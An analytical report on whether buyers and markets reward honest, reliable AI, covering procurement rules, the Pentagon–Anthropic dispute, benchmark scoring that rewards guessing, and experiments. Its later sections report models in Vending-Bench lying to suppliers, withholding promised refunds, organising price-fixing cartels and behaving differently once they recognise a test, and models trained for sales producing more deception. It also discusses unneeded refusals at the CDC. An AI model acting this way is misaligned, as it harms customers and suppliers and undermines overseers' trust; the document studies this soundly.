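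In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 54% of executives said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had sped up their use of AI. Their reasons included greater trust in the models' accuracy and explanations, quicker results, less work on prompts and easier integration. Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* advises buyers to compare models by type, performance and cost-efficiency, and lists accuracy under performance.

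Info-Tech's case studies are more revealing than its percentages. Jessica McDonald, the CIO of Alpine Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, lacked the in-house expertise to evaluate AI vendors rigorously. She met a start-up's founder at a conference, talked with him several times to judge his credibility, and later commissioned a small trial. In about five days of work, the start-up ranked power poles by their risk of defects and gave reasons for each position. This was a careful way to choose a supplier on a small budget, but the ranking could be wrong even if the founder was persuasive and the reasons were plausible. Sending crews to inspect a sample of the poles would test it.

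The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power gave Copilot to 1,000 employees. It had no earlier productivity figures for comparison, but its leaders decided to keep paying for the tool because about 99% of the employees used it every day and staff reported saving a lot of time. Heavy use is decent evidence that people find a tool helpful but much weaker evidence that its answers are correct, since an assistant that flattered its users and never admitted doubt might be just as popular.

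Many companies also lack procedures that would catch the difference. In IDC's survey, only 27% had comprehensive rules for governing AI, and 56% were still writing theirs. IDC's definition of comprehensive rules covers security, data protection, privacy and sovereignty (control over where data and AI systems are located), so a company could meet it without counting its chatbot's errors.

### What US agencies must ask for

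Written requirements show more precisely what a buyer will insist on. Some buyers ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The certificate means an auditor has examined the supplier's procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the vendors of models A and B in the airline example could both be certified.

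The US government has gone further and put truthfulness into its purchasing rules. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is missing or contradictory. Ideologically neutral models must not slant their answers towards partisan views unless the user asks for them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office also known as M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply both requirements.

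The duty to admit uncertainty covers honesty as well as accuracy, so it is more ambitious than the accuracy thresholds that large companies negotiate. But the evidence suppliers must provide is much less ambitious than the duty.

| What the agency requests | Required or optional | Is it evidence of honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | Required | No |
| A model, system or data card, in which the developer describes its product | Required | Only if the developer chose to include relevant test scores |
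| Guides for users | Required | No |
| A way for users to send feedback on bad outputs | Required | Only after purchase, and only for faults that users notice |
| An account of training steps that affect factual accuracy | Optional | Indirectly |
| Instructions given to the model for cases where information is incomplete or contradictory | Optional | Partly, since they show what the developer intended |
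| The vendor's scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Optional | Yes, though the vendor runs the tests |
| Features that make the model cite its sources | Optional | Indirectly, since they help users check answers |

A supplier can therefore meet the minimum with documents that most developers already publish, without measuring honesty. Vought sets no pass mark and does not tell agencies to run their own tests. Agencies often buy through resellers, and he accepts that what they can learn in those cases depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

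The penalty is more serious. Agencies should make the requirements a contractual condition for payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives vendors a strong reason to fix outputs that someone reports, but less reason to fix errors that go unreported. A vendor could also respond to a complaint as Aesthetify did, by suppressing the offending words without changing the model.

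The neutrality condition may also draw developers' attention away from truth-seeking. Vought's example of a test for political bias is to ask a model paired questions from opposite political sides and compare the answers. A developer can prepare for that test without making its model any less likely to invent a rule about pension payments. Agency staff who report violations will also judge truth by what they already believe, and Hendrycks expects models to learn to flatter in that situation. This will matter less if agencies check disputed answers against evidence before they demand a correction.

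The rules cover a sizeable market. Lawfare cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that agencies increasingly use language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the two principles. But the rules exempt national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, and they lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

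### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tried to exclude the AI developer Anthropic for insisting on caution. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The department's usage policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

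That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms.

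Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about two parallel designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one along with the wider bans, holding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A week later, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not entirely united on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one,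 and it still stands for now. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

Anthropic told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular job. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the market favoured honest AI, Anthropic should have been rewarded for telling the customer this, or at least not punished. Hegseth's remark about other vendors describes what Hendrycks fears, that a buyer will pass over a constrained supplier because less constrained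 ones are available.

However, the dispute concerned the company's honesty and caution, and it shows little about how Claude behaves. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Apart from the negotiations, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The dispute is therefore reasonable evidence that a powerful buyer may reject a supplier's limits on use, though it does little to show that buyers avoid honest models.

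The government's defence also appealed to a kind of reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, cited Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Commanders do need to know that a system will keep working, and a model that stops without warning is unpredictable even when stopping is justified. It is less clear that this fear explains the designation. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that it kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation. The government was also still discussing how to work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

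The case is too political to be a reliable guide to how an airline or a bank would behave, but any customer has the same freedom to choose its vendors. Both sides accept that the department has this freedom, so even if Anthropic won completely in court, the department would not have to buy from it again. The department also doesn't need to designate anyone a security risk in order to favour suppliers that set no limits on how their AI is used. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered it to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

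### What moves purchases

In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% of companies were using OpenAI's models in production in January 2026 and 44% were using Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, but its share was falling as Anthropic and Google gained. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so it had little reason to exaggerate that trend. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, from the data firm Yipit, in which adoption was around 85% for OpenAI and nearly 55% for Anthropic.

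The executives linked Anthropic's gains to its models' rapidly growing abilities, especially in software development and data analysis. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, although older ones cost less. OpenAI's customers more often kept older models, because they had adopted them early and still found them good enough. OpenAI led in customer support, one of the first uses companies tried, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of that lead to OpenAI's having arrived first.

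This pattern fits the conditions for selection set out at the start. A programmer finds out quickly when code does not run, so can recognize a better coding model within days. A customer-support manager may never learn that the chatbot gave a passenger the wrong refund period, and is more likely to keep whatever the company installed first. If that explains the difference, buyers reward reliability where they can see it. But coding models may also have improved faster than support chatbots, and a survey of 100 executives cannot rule that out.

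Market shares also don't show whether buyers chose a model for its reliability or its capability. Newer models tend to do more and make fewer mistakes, so a company that upgrades gets both improvements but may have wanted only one. To isolate the effect of reliability, researchers would have to compare how many companies bought models with similar abilities and prices but different error rates. If the more reliable models gained customers only when they were also more capable, there would be little evidence that buyers reward reliability itself.

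Dataiku's figures on switching leave the same uncertainty. More than half of the CIOs it surveyed had changed models, so companies can act on what they know about a product. Most switched mainly to save money, but they may still have considered errors, because a company may first discard every model that falls below some standard and then pick the cheapest of the rest. In that case, buyers put no pressure on vendors to exceed the standard. If the airline in the earlier example accepts any model that is wrong in no more than 2% of conversations, model B qualifies, and model A's vendor gains no advantage from its lower rate of 0.5%.

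Companies increasingly use several models at once, which makes comparison easier. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Dataiku reports that 93% of CIOs find different models better for different uses and say that this requires continual evaluation. Comparison can change buyers' opinions substantially. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, software developers were less willing to recommend Microsoft's Copilot after they tried Cursor, a rival coding tool. Copilot's net promoter score, which measures this willingness, fell by 48 points.

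Using several models also lets a company move work away from a faulty one at little expense. An airline that dislikes one model's refund advice can send refund questions to another and keep the first for translating emails. But this is easy only if the company planned for it. Dataiku warns that many companies have written their prompts and software around one model, so replacing it takes an engineering project. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz also report that switching is getting more expensive. Both firms have commercial reasons to say so, since Dataiku sells the remedy and Andreessen Horowitz gains if loyal customers make OpenAI more valuable. The claim is still plausible, and it means that a company may keep a moderately unreliable model for years if its errors cost less than the engineering work to replace it.

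### When caution looks like a fault

Buyers are likely to hear more about excessive caution than about errors, even if the errors do more damage, because users always notice a refusal but miss many wrong answers.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Safeguards designed for the general public can easily get in the way of a health agency's legitimate work. Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. Although the refusals had caused a brief inconvenience, the government's lawyers brought them up repeatedly in the 2026 lawsuit as part of the case for excluding the company.

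The market worked as it should when the CDC complained and Anthropic removed refusals that served no purpose. Anthropic could make this exception safely because it knew who the customer was and what the agency did. A developer cannot investigate every complaint from millions of users this way. If it instead makes the model refuse less often in general, it will also remove some refusals that protect people.

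Customer-service statistics usually don't distinguish between a chatbot refusing a request that seems dangerous and honestly reporting that it doesn't have an answer. If a chatbot follows a rule against explaining how to culture a pathogen, or says it can't find the refund period, the conversation counts as unresolved and a member of staff may take over. A manager who sets out to reduce the number of unresolved conversations will favour models that refuse less, and also models that more often present guesses as facts.

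### How a test decides which model wins

A buyer who runs tests can avoid this mistake, but many standard tests have it built in. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up claims.

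Models will always face questions that they can't answer. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has been through only its first stage of training can be expected to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Vempala, one of the co-authors, argues in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it makes the problem worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Letting the model search for answers helps, but when the search finds nothing, such scoring still rewards a guess.

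The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus *k*. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, it pays to answer however small the chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, it pays only when the model is more than 50% sure, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already work this way, including entrance exams for Indian universities and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

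The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher on a test. Suppose an airline tests two models with the same knowledge on 1,000 passenger questions. Both answer 800 with high confidence and get 780 of those right. On the other 200, the cautious model replies "I don't know", while the guessing model makes up answers and gets 60 right.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Cautious model (780 right, 20 wrong) | Guessing model (840 right, 160 wrong) | Winner |
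|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 840 | Guessing |
| 1 | 760 | 680 | Cautious |
| 3 | 720 | 360 | Cautious |

Without a penalty, the airline buys the model that gives eight times as many wrong answers. It may believe it chose the more accurate model, because benchmarks usually define accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, which is 84% for the guessing model and 78% for the cautious one. But 97.5% of the cautious model's statements are true, compared with 84% of the guessing model's. A warranty that promises 95% correct answers has the same flaw if it counts "I don't know" as a failure. So do the optional scores in the federal rules, if a vendor marks its model down for admitting doubt about an ambiguous question.

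Developers have noticed that high accuracy scores help sell models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, acknowledges that scoreboards based only on accuracy give developers a reason to build models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the scoring systems developers use in training. If those systems favour long and confident answers, the model learns to invent details.

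Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Blaming benchmarks is convenient for developers, who could train their models to admit ignorance and accept the lower scores. The argument is also theoretical. It proves that guessing maximises the score on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, but it does not measure how many of today's hallucinations come from developers' efforts to do well on such tests. Its practical lesson for buyers still holds, because the arithmetic does not depend on why models guess.

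Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines how confident a model should be before answering. A model that follows these instructions properly can do well at every confidence threshold. Without a stated penalty, no imperfect model will be best for every customer, since a hospital and a games company want different amounts of caution. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks changed in this way, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while nine others reward bluffing.

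An airline can write its own test without waiting for the benchmarks to change, and set the penalty for errors according to what they cost. Suppose a staff member answers whenever the chatbot says it doesn't know, which costs $5 each time. Any answer from the chatbot saves that $5, but a wrong one may lead to a $650 claim.

| What the airline counts | Average cost of a wrong answer | Penalty *k* | How sure the chatbot should be before answering |
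|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, if 0.1% of errors lead to one | $0.65 | Below zero | It should always answer |
| Claims, if 1% of errors lead to one | $6.50 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Passengers' own losses, at $10 an error | $10 | 1 | 50% |
| Claims, if about 3% of errors lead to one | $20 | 3 | 75% |

At the lowest claim rate, the airline saves money even when the chatbot is wrong, because an error costs it 65 cents on average, while having staff answer the question costs $5. A test based on the airline's own accounts would then correctly pick the guessing model. If the airline also counted its passengers' losses, it would want the chatbot to hand over any question it had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. A guess is right only 30% of the time on the 200 difficult questions in the test, so the airline would choose the cautious model and pay $1,000 for staff to answer them.

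## Experiments on AI rewarded for sales and profit

When an airline saves money by letting its chatbot guess, it does so at its passengers' expense. This conflict of interest grows when an AI system sells, bargains or handles refunds, because a false statement can then bring in money directly. A company wants its AI to tell it the truth, but it may gain when the same system misleads customers, suppliers or rivals. Researchers have run several experiments on what models do when only sales or profit count.

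### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In the sales experiment, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini then played 20 shoppers with different life stories, each of whom chose a pitch. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most shoppers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the shoppers thought of each pitch. El and Zou then compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products. The other two experiments worked the same way, with simulated voters and social media users.

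The models had instructions to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article. GPT-4o checked the sales results for unfair or deceptive business practices, and human checkers agreed with it in 18 of 20 cases. It checked the election and social media results for figures that the source did not contain. This second check catches an invented death toll but misses an invented quotation, and it counts a true figure from elsewhere as disinformation.

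El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single model and training method. The sales figures pair Llama's gain under ordinary training with its rise in deception under text feedback, and the election figures pair Llama's gain with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The gains are also percentage points above an even split between the trained and untrained model, while the harms are relative increases in fairly rare events. The table gives matching gains and harms for text feedback.

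| Setting | Model | Share of choices won by the trained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

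The evidence that Llama's sales pitches became more deceptive is weak. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. The evidence for Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much stronger, with about 17 posts containing unsupported figures before training and 49 after. But Llama's posts gained engagement while unsupported figures became rarer. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with shoppers and voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

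Deception can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales either. Even if the 2.6% of pitches that were misleading had won over every shopper, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points. A company could discard the pitches that GPT-4o flagged and keep most of the benefit.

Vaguer exaggeration is harder to remove because it is harder to disprove. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After ordinary training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which nobody can prove false. After training with text feedback, it called the case silicone, which the product description did not say but a buyer can check.

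El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. At the rate in the table, only one or two of its 49 descriptions would have been misleading, so the result shows that training made the model more persuasive but doesn't show that people were deceived.

The simulated shoppers never receive the product, so they can't return it, leave a bad review or refuse to buy from the seller again. In Klein and Leffler's model, the threat of losing repeat business keeps firms honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications. But a company that trained its model only on completed purchases would have the same problem, because returns arrive weeks later and might never reach the training data.

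OpenAI's service had a safeguard that blocked the researchers from training GPT-4o mini on the election task, but it had no comparable rule against training a model to sell or to attract attention.

### A year of running a vending machine

Running a business gives a model more chances to profit from lying than writing a single sales pitch does. *Vending-Bench 2*, by the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500, an email account and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. Andon Labs also runs real vending machines and used that experience to make the simulation harder. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model to maximise profits and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location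 and can email one another.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,018, a record when Andon Labs reported it in February 2026. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and never sent it. It also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought only from him, although it had ordered from others. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to fix prices. Inc. quotes the model weighing the risk of bad reviews against the time it would take to pay the refund.

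In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. An unscrupulous employer might want an agent like this, which deceives customers and tells its employer about it frankly.

According to *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie rather than a mistake only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The table combines Andon Labs' findings on models from February to September 2026. The balances are averages from runs without competitors.

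| Model | Reported | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | $8,018 | Left a promised refund unpaid, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Fixed prices, though less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Lied to a supplier, started price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
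| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

Newer models are not consistently more honest. Opus 4.8 was a clear improvement on its predecessors, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 lied again. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs had cited OpenAI's models as an example of good results without misconduct until GPT-6 Sol.

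Dishonest models were not consistently more profitable either, since the model that earned the most never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives reasons other than honesty for Opus 4.8's poor result. The model left its machine half empty, charged too much, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Futurism reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 also did badly, mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much. A model can be suspicious of others without lying to them, as Astra's result suggests. But if training tends to make models both honest and gullible, a company that chooses by profit will reject honest models because their gullibility loses money.

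Individual lies were sometimes profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Ignoring refunds saved little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover all six games, Opus 5 paid about $108 less per game, a small amount compared with the $7,900 to $10,500 that the three newest models averaged in the September Arena games.

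A business owner who looked only at money would have little reason to prefer Astra, which never lied, to GPT-6 Sol, which did. Running Astra for a simulated year costs $810 in OpenAI fees, compared with $104 for Sol. After these fees, Astra finishes about $380 ahead, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of more than $1,000 either way on Astra's average alone. On these figures, profit creates hardly any selection pressure for or against lying to suppliers.

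### What the simulated year leaves out

Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the things that affect sales. It does not mention reputation, so failing to refund a customer may have no effect on later sales. The models could report problems to management, but TechRepublic says every report received the same automated reply and nobody intervened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

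Some of these models might behave better if there were penalties. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down misconduct, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. It once rejected a price-fixing deal as risky and probably against the rules. Another time, it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, found no rule against colluding, and went ahead.

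In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 lied to a supplier and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though the difference could be due to chance. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. If so, stricter enforcement would stop only the misconduct that is easy to detect.

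The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a later model, Fable 5.2, that recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as test questions, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could therefore make its conduct in these experiments worse or better than it would be in a real business. A model may lie more freely if it believes that nobody gets hurt, or behave better if it thinks it is being graded.

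Tests with real customers would help settle this, and Andon Labs has started running them in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models start their own businesses and sell to the public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and rules that required easy refunds and banned cold outreach. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's lost the least, an average of $89 each, but sold nothing. Other businesses made a handful of sales, far too few to show whether honest sellers keep more customers.

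A company could also forbid lying. Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 received no ethical guidelines, and TechRepublic cites research in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But El and Zou's models were instructed to stay truthful, and most of them still produced more misleading texts after training. A rule may be enough for a finished model but not for one whose training keeps rewarding deception. Running Vending-Bench with and without a sentence forbidding false statements to suppliers and customers would show how much such a rule changes a model's behaviour and how much profit it costs.

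### When the deployer's interest differs from the user's

A deployer can also use the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see, to tell a model to favour the company over the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studies twelve language models given system prompts with a mild cue to recommend a sponsor's product. These cues work because models give the system prompt priority over what the user writes. But a user could prevent the sponsored recommendation with a prompt of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) that asked for a table.

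A table probably helps because the model has to list the products' prices and features side by side. If so, the model was able to make a fair comparison but didn't until it was asked for a table, which is a failure of honesty even if every sentence it wrote was true. Asking for a table is easy, but only users who suspect a problem will think to do it.

This sort of steering is difficult to measure. The evaluation that *Just Ask for a Table* reproduces uses a separate language model to classify the answers. The paper puts the agreement between the best such judge and human raters at about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. These judges are therefore fairly reliable for counting how often a model names the sponsor's product, but not for deciding whether it did so unfairly.

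*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. A system's owner may want to bias its recommendations but must also serve users well enough to keep them. Users can respond by changing the data they share, and the owner can anticipate and correct for those changes. The paper presents algorithms for finding cases in which the two sides have enough in common for an accurate model to be possible.

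This shared interest limits how much a company will deceive its customers, but doesn't make it honest. In an invented example, a shop's AI assistant steers 1,000 customers to sponsored headphones. The shop earns an extra $5 on each pair, and each customer pays $8 more than an equally good pair would cost. The shop gains $5,000 and its customers lose $8,000. If every customer who notices leaves, and each was worth $100 in future profit, the steering is profitable as long as fewer than 5% notice. A larger overcharge would bring in more per sale, but more customers would notice it, so the shop does best with a deception small enough for most people to miss.

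Simulated users can't show where that limit is, because they can't go to another shop and have no past experience with this one. Real users may check a price elsewhere before they buy. Regulators may also treat hidden sponsorship as deceptive advertising, a risk that doesn't affect the model's answer.

### What law and lost business would catch

Real firms face fraud law, complaints and the loss of customers, so the experiments probably overstate how profitable dishonesty is. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Sherman Act prohibits price-fixing. Opus 5 wrote at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed similar arrangements. Legal and commercial pressures are much less effective when the person deceived never finds out.

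| Conduct in the experiments | Who could notice | Likely result in a real market |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a product's material | The buyer, on delivery | Returns and bad reviews, and a regulator if it happens often |
| Claiming "high-quality materials" | Hardly anyone | Nothing |
| Promising a $3.50 refund and not sending it | The customer | A complaint or a disputed card payment, but no lawsuit |
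| Inventing a rival supplier's quote | The supplier, if it can check with the rival | Usually nothing |
| Keeping goods delivered by mistake | The supplier, when it checks its stock | A bill, or the end of the account |
| Fixing prices by email | A rival or employee who reports it, or an investigator | Rarely discovered, but the penalties are heavy |
| Steering users to a sponsored product | A user who compares prices | Some lost customers |

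Lies about a product are the easiest to catch because the buyer eventually receives the product. Lies to suppliers are much harder to detect. A supplier that cuts its price to match an invented quote loses money on every order but has no reason to suspect the quote is fake, and the business that owns the AI system profits from the supplier's loss. Shoppers who overpay because of a cartel also have no way to see the agreement, although each may lose only a few cents.

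AI agents leave better evidence of misconduct than most human employees. After one price-fixing deal, Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "confirmed the collusion with both parties", and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A lawyer who obtained these records would have little trouble proving intent. But someone must first suspect misconduct and ask for the records, and a company that profits from the misconduct has little reason to look.

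A company might still avoid an agent that invents price histories for suppliers, because the agent might also invent figures for its employer. El and Zou cite research by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to behave deceptively in other areas. If lying to suppliers spreads in this way, a business that wants truthful accounts has a selfish reason to buy a model that is honest with everyone. That reason disappears if developers can train a model to be truthful to its employer and deceptive to others. El and Zou did not test which is the case, but they could test this by asking their trained sales models to tell the seller which claims in each pitch the product description does not support.

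## How far the pressure reaches consumer chatbots

Consumers get some of the accuracy that businesses pay for when both use the same model. For example, someone who asks a free chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous benefits from an airline's demand for accurate answers, even though the airline has no reason to care about that person. How much consumers benefit depends on what developers share between their business and consumer products, and on how much revenue comes from each.

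### Where the money comes from

OpenAI made its name with consumers, but companies now supply about half its revenue. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026), a note by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, put their share above 40% in April 2026. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that it passed 50% in the third quarter. Anthropic depends on companies much more. In *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, EMARKETER put their share at 80% in mid-2026 and expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

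| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Share from businesses | Just over 50% | About 80% in mid-2026 |
| Implied consumer revenue for the quarter | Just under $5 billion | About $3.4 billion, if the share held |

The Anthropic share is less certain than it looks. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, also gives a figure of 80%, but for a different category, sales charged by usage. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a freelance programmer could count as either.

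Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion using its own method and about $70 billion using one similar to Anthropic's. If all of the extra $20 billion came from businesses, they would account for about 64% of OpenAI's revenue instead of 50%.

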